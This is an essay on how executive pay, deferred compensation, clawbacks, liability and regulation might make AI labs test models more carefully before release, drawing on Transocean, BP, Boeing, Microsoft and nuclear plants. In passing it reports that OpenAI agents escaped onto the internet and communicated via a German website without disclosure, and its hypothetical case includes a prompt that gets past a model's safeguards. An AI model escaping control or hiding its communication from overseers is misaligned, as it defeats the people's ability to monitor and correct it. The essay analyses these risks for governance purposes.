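*Bonuses come first at Transocean* (Barr, 2011) called the announcement the corporate public relations blunder of the year and the company's apology empty. Within days of the announcement, senior executives gave their safety bonuses, worth more than $250,000 in total, to a memorial fund for the victims' families. The SEC asked why the committee had paid for safety in 2010 after refusing to in 2008 and 2009, and how the Deepwater Horizon compared with the company's other rigs. Transocean disclosed that severity rates for individual rigs ranged from zero to 677.7, so the fleet average of 35.4 had hidden at least one extremely bad result.

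Transocean had reported its "best-ever" injury rate for 2009, a year with four deaths. The committee recognised the problem and cancelled that year's bonus, but it kept the injury rate in the formula and left safety's weight in the bonus at 25% for 2011. It was later more lenient after nine deaths than it had been after these four. A board that can override a formula can correct a perverse result, but executives deciding whether to take a risk can't predict whether it will.

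### How BP changed its bonuses

Bob Dudley, who became BP's chief executive in October 2010, announced that bonuses for the last three months of that year would depend only on how well each business reduced operational risk and met safety and compliance standards. BP later returned to mixed targets, and by 2013 safety determined 30% of executives' annual bonuses. Its safety measures included leaks and serious failures of equipment or processes as well as injuries. Leaks are a more useful warning than minor injuries because a large leak of oil or gas can cause an explosion.

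BP reported 74 process failures of the most serious kind in 2011 and 20 in 2015. But in those years it also sold many oilfields and refineries, including Texas City, to help pay for the spill, and a smaller company should have fewer accidents. It had also created a safety division with the power to intervene in operations. The change in pay may have helped, but BP's totals aren't enough to tell how much.

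In April 2016, 59% of BP shareholders' votes went against chief executive Bob Dudley's pay of almost $20 million for 2015, a year in which the company had made a record loss. Good scores for safety and operations had contributed to his bonus. A safety bonus is supposed to pay out even when profits are bad, because the temptation to save money on safety is greatest then, but boards may find the payout hard to defend.

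### Boeing before and after January 2024

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases flight-control software relied on a faulty reading from a single sensor and repeatedly pushed the nose down. A US House of Representatives committee concluded in 2020 that competition with Airbus had put Boeing under great pressure to stay on schedule, cut costs and avoid extra pilot training. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if its pilots needed training in a simulator, which gave Boeing a direct financial reason to play down the new software.

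Boeing executives' bonuses depended on financial results such as profit and cash flow. In June 2018 Ed Pierson, a senior manager at the factory, asked his superiors to stop the production line because exhausted workers were making mistakes. Boeing went ahead with an increase to 52 aircraft a month. But the software failure was one of design, and investigators did not blame the crashes on the pace of production. The evidence that schedules and costs affected safety is much stronger than the evidence that any executive's bonus did.

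By 2022 Boeing had tied a quarter of its annual bonuses to operational goals, including safety and quality, but this did not prevent another serious failure. On 5 January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight because Boeing workers had not replaced the four bolts that held it in place. Two months later, Boeing raised the weight of safety and quality to 60% of bonuses in its commercial aircraft division. In its other divisions, operational goals still determined 25% of bonuses but now covered only safety and quality.

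Boeing has shown signs of improvement since. In September 2025, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) let it resume certifying some of its own aircraft as safe to fly. In October, the FAA raised the monthly production limit it had set after the accident from 38 aircraft to 42.

Bonuses were probably not the main reason Boeing's quality improved. Boeing had to improve quality before the FAA would let it build more aircraft, and four extra aircraft a month, at roughly $50 million each, bring in $200 million. Boeing also had a new chief executive and more inspections, so it is impossible to isolate the effect of the pay change.

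### Microsoft's security score

Microsoft's security bonus is the closest of these cases to AI because it rewards preventing harm from software that the company keeps changing after release. In 2023 hackers linked to China broke into Microsoft's cloud email and read senior US officials' messages. A government review board blamed a series of avoidable errors by Microsoft and its inadequate security culture. In May 2024 Microsoft announced that part of its senior leaders' pay would depend on progress in security.

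Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, asked for a smaller cash bonus for the year to June 2024 because of the cyberattacks, and received $5.2 million. Pringle (2024) reports that his total pay still rose by more than 60%. The new security measure first affected pay the following year. GeekWire describes it as part of an effort to appease regulators and lawmakers.

Microsoft's *Notice of Annual Shareholders Meeting and Proxy Statement 2025* (2025) reports that security had a 10% weight in Nadella's cash bonus, which had a target of $7.5 million. His share award, with a target value of $50 million, depended on revenue growth and on how Microsoft's share price performed against other companies'.

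| What Nadella's pay depended on | Weight | Value at target |
|---|---|---|
| Security | 10% of the cash bonus | $0.75 million |
| Growth in Xbox content and services revenue | 15% of the share award | $7.5 million |
| Growth in revenue from Azure and similar cloud services | 35% of the share award | $17.5 million |

Xbox revenue therefore counted for ten times as much as security. (Each year's revenue results determine a third of three overlapping share awards, so the last two amounts are approximate.)

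The independent directors scored Nadella's work on security at 140% on a scale from zero to 200%, the lowest of his three operational scores. That score earned him $1.05 million, so a score of zero would have cut his total pay by only about 1%.

Microsoft justifies the score mainly by describing its security work. It had assigned the equivalent of 34,000 full-time engineers to security, strengthened its systems for checking users' identities and helped more than 700 rural hospitals. None of this establishes that attackers succeeded less often. The directors had some reason not to count breaches, because the number depends partly on how hard attackers try, and a bonus for a low count would discourage staff from looking for breaches. But directors can easily be generous when they score effort. The board's compensation committee gave each of the four other top executives a combined score of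 between 140% and 157% for security, products and culture.

In July 2025, days after the year covered by these scores, attackers began exploiting flaws in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software. They broke into more than 400 organisations, including the agency that maintains America's nuclear weapons. Microsoft's first fix had been incomplete. One breach doesn't prove that the bonus failed, but it is hard to find evidence that it worked.

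The attack happened during the period covered by the 2026 proxy statement. Nadella's cash bonus rose that year from $9.56 million to $10.3 million, while his total pay fell to $90.6 million, according to Rediff's *How Much Is Satya Nadella Paid?*. Multiplayer.it's *Il calo di Xbox frena il compenso di Satya Nadella* reports that falling Xbox revenue had held back his incentive pay. Neither article gives a security score, so it is unclear whether the directors penalised him for SharePoint, but any penalty was too small to stop his bonus from rising.

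Microsoft also made security part of every employee's performance review in 2024. This may matter more than 1% of the chief executive's pay, because it gives engineers who want a promotion a reason to fix security flaws.

### When staff stop reporting

A safety bonus can reduce reported injuries without making work much safer. Suppose a factory has 40 injuries a year and workers report 90% of them, or 36. After the company introduces a bonus for low injury rates, injuries fall to 38, but workers report only 60% of them. The official count drops by 36%, to 23, while actual injuries fall by only 5%.

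The US Government Accountability Office estimated in 2012 that 22% of American manufacturers rewarded workers for low injury rates and 14% rewarded safe behaviour, such as wearing protective equipment. Several experts told the office that rewarding low rates could discourage workers from reporting injuries, but the office found little research on whether this happened.

Hester Lipscomb and colleagues surveyed about 1,000 apprentice carpenters for a 2013 study. Injury reporting was 50% less common where employers disciplined workers for getting hurt. They found little connection between reporting and safety bonuses themselves, although many apprentices feared reprisals for reporting. The survey relied on workers' memories and can't prove cause and effect, but it suggests that the threat of punishment discourages reporting more than the loss of a small bonus does.

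Most of this research concerns workers hiding their own injuries, but executives have larger bonuses at stake and can influence what hundreds of people report. In 2009 the same office found that more than a third of the occupational health practitioners it surveyed had felt pressure to give workers too little treatment, sometimes to keep an injury out of official records.

Comparing minor accidents with deaths, which are much harder to conceal, can help detect unreported injuries. At Transocean, the injury rate fell for two years while deaths rose from two to four to nine. Workers may have been reporting fewer of their injuries, or better protection against small accidents may have done nothing to prevent large ones. At an AI lab, the equivalent of an unreported injury is a worrying test result that nobody writes down, and there may be no equivalent of a death to expose it.

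### Nuclear plants that had to make a profit

Until around 2000, American regulators set the prices that most owners of nuclear plants could charge, and owners could usually pass their costs on to customers. Many states then opened their electricity markets to competition, and utilities sold about half of the country's reactors to companies that earned only what the market paid for their power. If financial pressure usually made companies careless, this change should have made nuclear power more dangerous.

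In *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (2014), Catherine Hausman compared changes in safety at the reactors that were sold with changes at other reactors over the same years. Her measures included unplanned shutdowns, fires, workers' radiation exposure and serious violations of safety rules. Safety did not get worse after the sales, and it improved on some measures.

Part of the explanation is that unsafe reactors are often shut down. A 1,000-megawatt reactor that sells power at $40 per megawatt-hour loses $960,000 in revenue for every day it is shut, while its owner still pays most of the same costs. Maintenance that prevents a dangerous fault can therefore also protect profits. This is a much stronger incentive than a bonus in which safety has a 10% weight, and it doesn't depend on a board's judgement.

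Owners also can't easily hide problems. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) stations inspectors permanently at each plant and can order a reactor to shut down. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which sends experienced staff from other plants to inspect each site. Its ratings go to the companies' chief executives and affect insurance premiums. Under federal law, a serious accident at one plant can oblige the owners of all the others to help pay for the damage, so each owner has a financial reason to care how safely the others operate.

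Hausman's study can't show whether the risk of a catastrophe changed, because no American reactor had one in those years. Serious danger can also build up at a plant that is running profitably. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten through the steel of the reactor lid, leaving only a thin inner lining. The owner had resisted an earlier shutdown for inspection, and the NRC had let the plant keep running for several more weeks. The owner's own inquiry found that senior managers' bonuses rewarded production more than safety.

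Frontier labs have fewer of these protections. OpenAI has brought in outside assessors, but they can't shut down a model as the NRC can shut down a reactor. No law makes one lab pay for another's accident. An accident doesn't necessarily interrupt a lab's sales, either. OpenAI began releasing its next flagship model less than two months after the attack on Hugging Face.

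## Proposals for AI labs, tested against the evidence

Few proposals about pay at AI labs have been published, and most are informal. The best known is to pay risk evaluators, the staff who judge whether a model is dangerous, in cash rather than shares. An evaluator who owns shares can lose a lot of money by reporting a danger that stops a launch. People who work on AI safety have argued online about this proposal since 2024.

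*Employee Incentives Make AGI Lab Pauses More Costly*, an online post, argues that labs have a reason never to pause development of stronger models, because their researchers may leave for rivals that carry on. The post recommends warning staff early, giving them other projects and offering paid leave. One reader replied that labs should pay mainly in money that keeps its value during a pause, and another suggested buying back the shares staff already hold. Similarly, *some thoughts on what would make me endorse an agi lab* suggests telling every new employee that a planned pause might sharply reduce the value of their equity.

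Later vesting that depends on a safety record, clawback after a serious incident and bonuses linked to safety all come from other industries. Nobody seems to have worked out detailed versions for labs, so the terms in the last three rows of the table are adapted from those industries. *Both eyes open* (2023) comes closest to a clawback designed for AI. In its formal model, a government pays private regulators and takes the money back if they fail to catch an unsafe company, which would discipline the regulators but not the lab's staff.

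| Proposal | People covered | Trigger | Judge | Duration | Likeliest evasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cash instead of equity | Risk evaluators | None | None needed | As long as they do the job | Promising an evaluator a later job with equity |
| Later vesting | People who approve releases | A bad safety record | Outside panel | About four years | Paying a higher salary instead |
| Clawback | Executives and approvers | A serious incident | Board, then a court | Five to seven years | Calling the incident minor |
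| Safety-linked bonus | Executives or all staff | A yearly score | Board committee | One year | Choosing measures that are easy to meet |

### Paying evaluators in cash

The cost of replacing equity with cash depends on how many employees the lab includes. At OpenAI's average stock pay for 2025, about $1.5 million per employee, it would be $75 million a year for 50 evaluators, which a large lab can afford, and $6 billion a year for the whole staff.

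Another objection is that colleagues may take a warning more seriously from someone who will lose money if the lab acts on it, and may treat an evaluator paid on different terms as an outsider. Critics of this view answer that a lab should respond to the evidence of danger, regardless of what the person giving the warning stands to lose. The participant who raised the objection still favoured cash, and Holmstrom and Milgrom's model also supports a fixed salary for work that is hard to measure.

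Paying evaluators in cash instead of shares helps less if the lab ignores their warnings. In 2026 OpenAI employees warned executives about poor monitoring, and the executives reportedly kept to the release schedule. Paying those employees differently would not have changed the executives' response. But the public hears only about warnings that employees gave, so the number of evaluators who stayed silent to protect their shares is unknown.

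### Ideas borrowed from other industries

Labs have been shortening the time staff wait for equity. OpenAI halved the wait for new employees and later abolished it, and xAI shortened its own in the summer of 2025, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI to End Equity Vesting Period for Employees, WSJ Says* (2025). Anthropic still had a six-month wait when Jacob Coxon resigned after four months, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports. A lab could abolish this initial wait and still defer the pay of the few people who approve releases.

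Tying their shares to one model's record is awkward, because labs replace models every few months. Harm can also appear after a lab has withdrawn the model. The wait should therefore run from the release date, regardless of how long the model stays on sale.

Clawback is best kept for people who have already been paid, since even Wells Fargo relied mainly on cancelling pay it still held. Anthropic's clawback policy would also need a new trigger, because it currently applies only when the company corrects its accounts.

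Safety bonuses have the weakest record. Transocean paid one for a year in which nine of its employees died, and Microsoft's security score determined about 1% of its chief executive's pay. A lab could reward staff for completing every planned test, but staff could then earn the reward more easily by planning fewer tests.

### A scheme for the people who approve releases

The following scheme combines the parts that worked best elsewhere. Its numbers are illustrative.

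| Term | Rule |
|---|---|
| People | The 15 or so people whose approval a release needs, and anyone who can overrule them |
| Amount | 40% of each year's share award, which the lab converts into cash and gives to an outside trustee to hold in government bonds |
| Wait | Four years for the whole amount, with no instalments |
| Test plan | The lab writes it before choosing a launch date, and outside evaluators must approve it and any later cuts |
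| Trigger | Skipping or shortening a required test, or hiding a result |
| Checks | The evaluators audit every release, and a serious incident leads to a full investigation |
| Judge | Three outsiders who own no shares in any lab and whom the lab can't dismiss |
| Penalty | All unpaid deferred pay for a deliberate breach, or half of that year's deferred pay for a careless one |
| Prompt reporting | Anyone who reports their own breach within a week pays a quarter of the usual penalty |
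| Leavers | They keep their deferred pay on the same terms, even if they criticise the lab |

The deferred money is in cash because shares would rise with a successful launch and could collapse if the lab paused. The four-year wait comes from UK banking, where 70% of bad outcomes came to light within that time. No comparable figure exists for AI models. Paying everything at the end avoids the weakness of the new UK rules, which allow yearly instalments.

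The trigger is the shortcut because this requires putting far less money at risk, $250,000 instead of $8.3 million in the earlier example. Outsiders have to approve the test plan because a board that wanted speed could otherwise approve one with hardly any tests.

### A rushed release and an unlucky one

Maria, a hypothetical head of product at an AI lab, owns $10 million of shares that she can sell. The lab awards her another $3 million a year, of which the scheme holds back $1.2 million. After four years, the scheme is holding $4.8 million for her.

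A rival then announces a launch. Under the test plan, evaluators have 30 days to find out whether the lab's new model can help with cyberattacks, but Maria and her colleagues stop the tests after ten days and release the model. The share price rises by 2%, which is worth $200,000 to her. Eight months later, criminals use the model to shut down several hospitals. Investigators learn from the lab's records that the tests were cut short, the judges rule that the breach was deliberate, and Maria loses the $4.8 million.

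The scheme should have deterred her. If audits and investigations catch half of all deliberate breaches, and she values each deferred dollar at 80 cents, breaking the plan has an expected cost of

0.5 × 0.8 × $4.8 million = $1.92 million.

That is almost ten times what she gained. Even after a single year, with only $1.2 million waiting, the expected cost would be $480,000.

But the gain grows with a person's shareholding, while the penalty depends only on deferred pay. A 2% rise in share value is worth more than $1.92 million to someone with over $96 million in shares, and would be worth $7.7 million on Dario Amodei's $384 million of recent stock units. Deferring part of a yearly award could not deter a founder who wanted to hurry. For founders, the useful part of the scheme is the evaluators' control over the test plan, which works only if the lab can't launch without the evaluators' approval.

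Now suppose that Maria's lab completes all 30 days of tests. Fourteen months after the release, a university team discovers a new kind of prompt that bypasses the model's safeguards. Thieves copy the method and steal $300 million before the lab can block it. One of Maria's deferred payments falls due during the investigation, so the trustee freezes it. The judges find that the lab followed the plan and hid nothing, so the trustee pays her with interest.

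If harm alone triggered the clawback, Maria could have lost $4.8 million because of a flaw she had no way of finding. The judges need a plan written before the release because, after a disaster, almost any flaw looks like something someone should have spotted. The thieves' victims get nothing from the scheme, so the lab itself would have to compensate them.

A harder case would be a flaw that the required 30 days of tests missed but 60 days would have revealed. Maria would again keep her money. The evaluators would have approved too short a test, and the scheme could at most lead them to require a longer one next time.

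### Whether staff would leave

A lab that adopted the scheme alone would make its approvers' jobs less attractive. If Maria values deferred pay at 80 cents on the dollar, deferring $1.2 million a year costs her $240,000 a year, ignoring interest. The lab could compensate her by deferring $1.5 million instead. Doing this for 15 people would add $4.5 million a year, a trivial amount for a lab with billions in revenue. The objection is much stronger against deferring the pay of thousands of researchers, because rivals could attract them by paying immediately.

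A rival lab could also cancel out a penalty by hiring Maria and compensating her for what she had lost. Only a rule that binds both employers can prevent this, as with British bankers who change jobs, so an American law would not stop a lab abroad from doing it.

### Whether people would hide incidents

Labs already have reasons to keep incidents quiet. WYSO's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026) reports that outside researchers found a group of OpenAI's agents had escaped onto the internet, starting in May 2026, and used a German website to communicate. The researchers wrote that OpenAI appeared to know about this and never disclosed it. OpenAI did not respond to questions about the incident. California requires companies to report "critical" incidents, but few incidents meet that threshold.

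The risk of losing $4.8 million would give Maria a personal reason to hide the shortened test. To counter that, the scheme would cut the penalty to $1.2 million if she reports the test within a week. If she hides it, she has a 50% chance of losing the full amount, an average loss of $2.4 million. Reporting is cheaper as long as investigators would catch more than a quarter of hidden breaches. If they caught only one in ten, hiding would cost her $480,000 on average and she would probably say nothing.

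The reduction also weakens the deterrent. If the lab kept selling the model, someone could rush a launch, confess and treat the $1.2 million as a fee. That fee is worth $960,000 to Maria today, so rushing would become worthwhile for anyone with more than $48 million in shares, down from $96 million without the reduction. A lab could deny the reduction to people who planned the breach, but its judges would then have to prove intent.

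Colleagues may be a better source of reports about a problem than the people responsible for it. Evaluators have less to lose by speaking up if they work separately from the launch team, are paid only in cash and report to someone outside that team. Outside evaluators can still depend on the lab for money. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* states that Anthropic hired the consultancy Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years. If that is right, Accenture has a strong reason to keep Anthropic happy. Labs could instead pay into a common fund, and an independent body would choose the evaluators and pay them from it.

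These measures don't make a lab's owners less eager to beat a rival. The owners could press evaluators to accept shorter tests, or quietly raise an employee's salary to make up for a penalty. To reduce the pressure to compete, a measure has to change what labs gain by being first, or limit all of them at once.

### "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, employees of the leading labs published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". More than 1,200 people signed it, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing AI development. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, notes that the signers didn't ask any company to slow down at the time.

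The signatories said that competitive pressure prevented any lab from slowing down alone, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. In Gan's model of three labs, when one lab almost stops its capability research, its rivals cut theirs only from 50% to 35% of their computing power. This achieves 27% of the risk reduction that the same limit would achieve if it applied to every lab.

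The statement placed no obligation on any lab. The US government has since set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which could help countries trust each other but doesn't limit anyone's pace.

### Amodei's plan and the antitrust problem

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed three steps in September. Each lab would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Labs in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Democratic governments would then seek an agreement with authoritarian states. He immediately committed Anthropic to the first step, and OpenAI made the same commitment that day.

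The evaluators could make an agreement on pace easier to keep by reporting a breach long before the lab deployed anything. This would reduce the secrecy that makes cheating tempting in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

American competition law makes the second step difficult. Suppose three labs agree to wait three months before training stronger models. Customers get better products three months later, and each lab avoids the cost of racing the others. A court might regard this as a cartel even if all three labs were worried about safety. The law firm guide *AI Pacing Agreements* (Holland & Knight) warns that such deals could count as agreements to restrict output or slow innovation under the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels. Existing exemptions, such as one for joint research, give only partial protection. *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026)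 reports that Amodei asked for a waiver so that labs could discuss joint limits.

Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a ruse. *The American Conservative* argues that heavy regulation would protect Anthropic from smaller companies that can't afford to comply. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but objects to letting the industry police itself.

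These are good reasons for a government to set the limits. If a law set a waiting period for every lab, the labs wouldn't need to agree among themselves. The law could still favour large companies, but less so if it covered only companies at or near the frontier, as Amodei proposes. Labs could also cooperate on safety research, which *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) recommends as a way to avoid a race to the bottom. Such cooperation is legally easier than agreeing on a speed limit, but it leaves each lab free to race.

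There is no public sign that the government has granted a waiver. Anthropic has started working with embedded evaluators. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) turned from agreements between labs to legislation. He wants compulsory risk assessments, outside tests and embedded evaluators. Under his proposal, a regulator could also stop a lab from training or releasing a model that didn't meet safety standards.

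His most unusual proposal would make a lab wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to improve its successor. He compares the wait to a control rod, which slows the reaction in a nuclear reactor. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait, during which it may still use the new model for safety and security research, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026).

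A lab can still sell the new model immediately, so the wait slows research rather than release. From August 2025 to June 2026, Anthropic launched its main models 12 to 111 days apart. A 14-day wait would probably have barely changed that schedule, but a wait of 60 to 90 days could have delayed several models.

Anthropic has also taken more demanding steps. Besides delaying its next pre-training run by at least six weeks, it has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and is moving more than 100 others, Mynavi News reports. But it also released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 in November. According to *Страх от загуба на контрол*, a Bulgarian news report, both Anthropic and OpenAI say they intend to slow down but not stop.

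### The White House Accord

On 29 September, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes its four layers. Companies should monitor their models for dangerous abilities, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor, and have an independent board committee oversee the results. OpenAI already had such a committee.

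The accord is voluntary and contains no penalties or limit on speed, so in Gan's model it does not slow the race. It could still reduce danger if auditors pushed labs to do more safety work. If every lab raised safety research from 5% to 25% of its computing power, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 54%, but the labs would also shift more computing power from customers to capability research. Adding a common limit on capability research would lower the probability to 4%. The starting figure of 75% is an assumption, so the comparison matters more than the percentages.

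Trump said that AI companies should police themselves. Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, argues that OpenAI's dismissal of staff shows the danger of relying on them to do so. Koch helps whistleblowers at AI companies, so he sees cases that outsiders don't, but mostly ones where something went wrong.

OpenAI and Anthropic have both brought in outside evaluators since the accord, although each had promised to do so more than two weeks before signing it.

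### Required tests before release

In July, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed an industry standards body that would test frontier models before release and might eventually coordinate a slowdown. Elon Musk suggested that labs let competitors examine their models before release, according to Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes*. Rivals would know where to look for flaws, but unlike an independent body, they would gain by exaggerating them to delay a launch.

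A common minimum testing period addresses the rivalry directly, because if every lab must test for 30 days, none can get ahead by testing for ten. Labs could still hurry their training, and the minimum might become the usual length even for models that need longer testing. Qi's claim that a compulsory wait would lower quality is a weak objection, since it doesn't follow from the equations in Qi's model. The FDA's experience suggests a more serious risk, that testers facing a fixed deadline may approve products too quickly. A testing law should therefore set a minimum period and let the regulator extend it.

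No federal law requires such tests. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that American AI legislation has largely stalled, but that this could change when Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027. Trump has dismissed calls for regulation and could veto a bill.

### Liability and insurance

Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm its product causes even if it was careful. Maria's lab would have to repay victims the $300 million that thieves stole by exploiting an unknown flaw. Amodei would keep the existing law and hold companies responsible for harm caused by a lack of care, even if they followed every AI regulation. Under that law, the victims might get nothing from Maria's lab.

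Strict liability gives a lab a reason to look for dangers that no test plan covers. Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea*, writes that support for it is growing, but warns that it might not work and could discourage open-source development. Strict liability also can't make a company pay more than it owns. In Choi and colleagues' model, even the right level of liability doesn't stop two firms from racing each other.

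Compulsory insurance could make a lab pay for risk before anything goes wrong. Suppose a lab must carry $50 billion of cover, and shortening a test adds 0.1 percentage points to the chance of a disaster that would exhaust the cover. An insurer that knew this would charge an extra $50 million before the launch. The same increase in risk would hardly change Maria's expected loss from a clawback.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that insurers would enforce minimum precautions against catastrophic risks. But to set fair premiums, they would have to estimate how much cutting testing time increases the risk, and they would have few serious AI accidents to learn from. Outsiders would still bear any harm above the insured amount.

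### Tax relief and a smaller prize

Some proposals would reward safety instead of punishing haste. *Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments through Negative and Positive Incentives* (2020), a formal model of technology races, finds that punishment can slow unsafe developers but also suppress innovation. Rewards for safe developers can speed up development while keeping it safe. This benefits society if safety keeps up, but it won't delay releases.

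Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, has proposed a 25% tax credit for research on AI security and responsible development. Haykel writes in *AI Security Tax Incentives* that, to qualify, a developer would have to spend more on this research than in the previous year, publish its findings and maintain a public plan for handling dangerous capabilities.

In Haykel's example, a company earns $1 billion before tax and spends $40 million on qualifying research. An ordinary 25% tax credit would cut its tax bill by $10 million, but Haykel describes that amount as income exempt from tax. At the 21% federal rate, the exemption would save only $2.1 million, or about 5% of the research cost. A loss-making lab would save nothing unless the government paid it the credit in cash or let it sell the credit, which Haykel suggests as options.

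Haykel cites the rushed testing of GPT-4o as a reason to act. A tax credit that made research cheaper might have given OpenAI better tests, but not necessarily more time to run them. Congress does not appear to have adopted the credit.

A windfall clause would reduce the reward for winning. A company that signs one promises to give away part of its profits if they become extraordinarily large. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* finds that, in Armstrong and colleagues' race model, such promises can in theory make full safety the best choice and leave every firm better off. The effect depends on whether competitors also sign and whether a court can enforce the promise against what might by then be the richest company in the world. Anthropic's founders have made a similar pledge to give away 80% of their equity, but it covers their personal shares and doesn't reduce the company's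 profits from winning.
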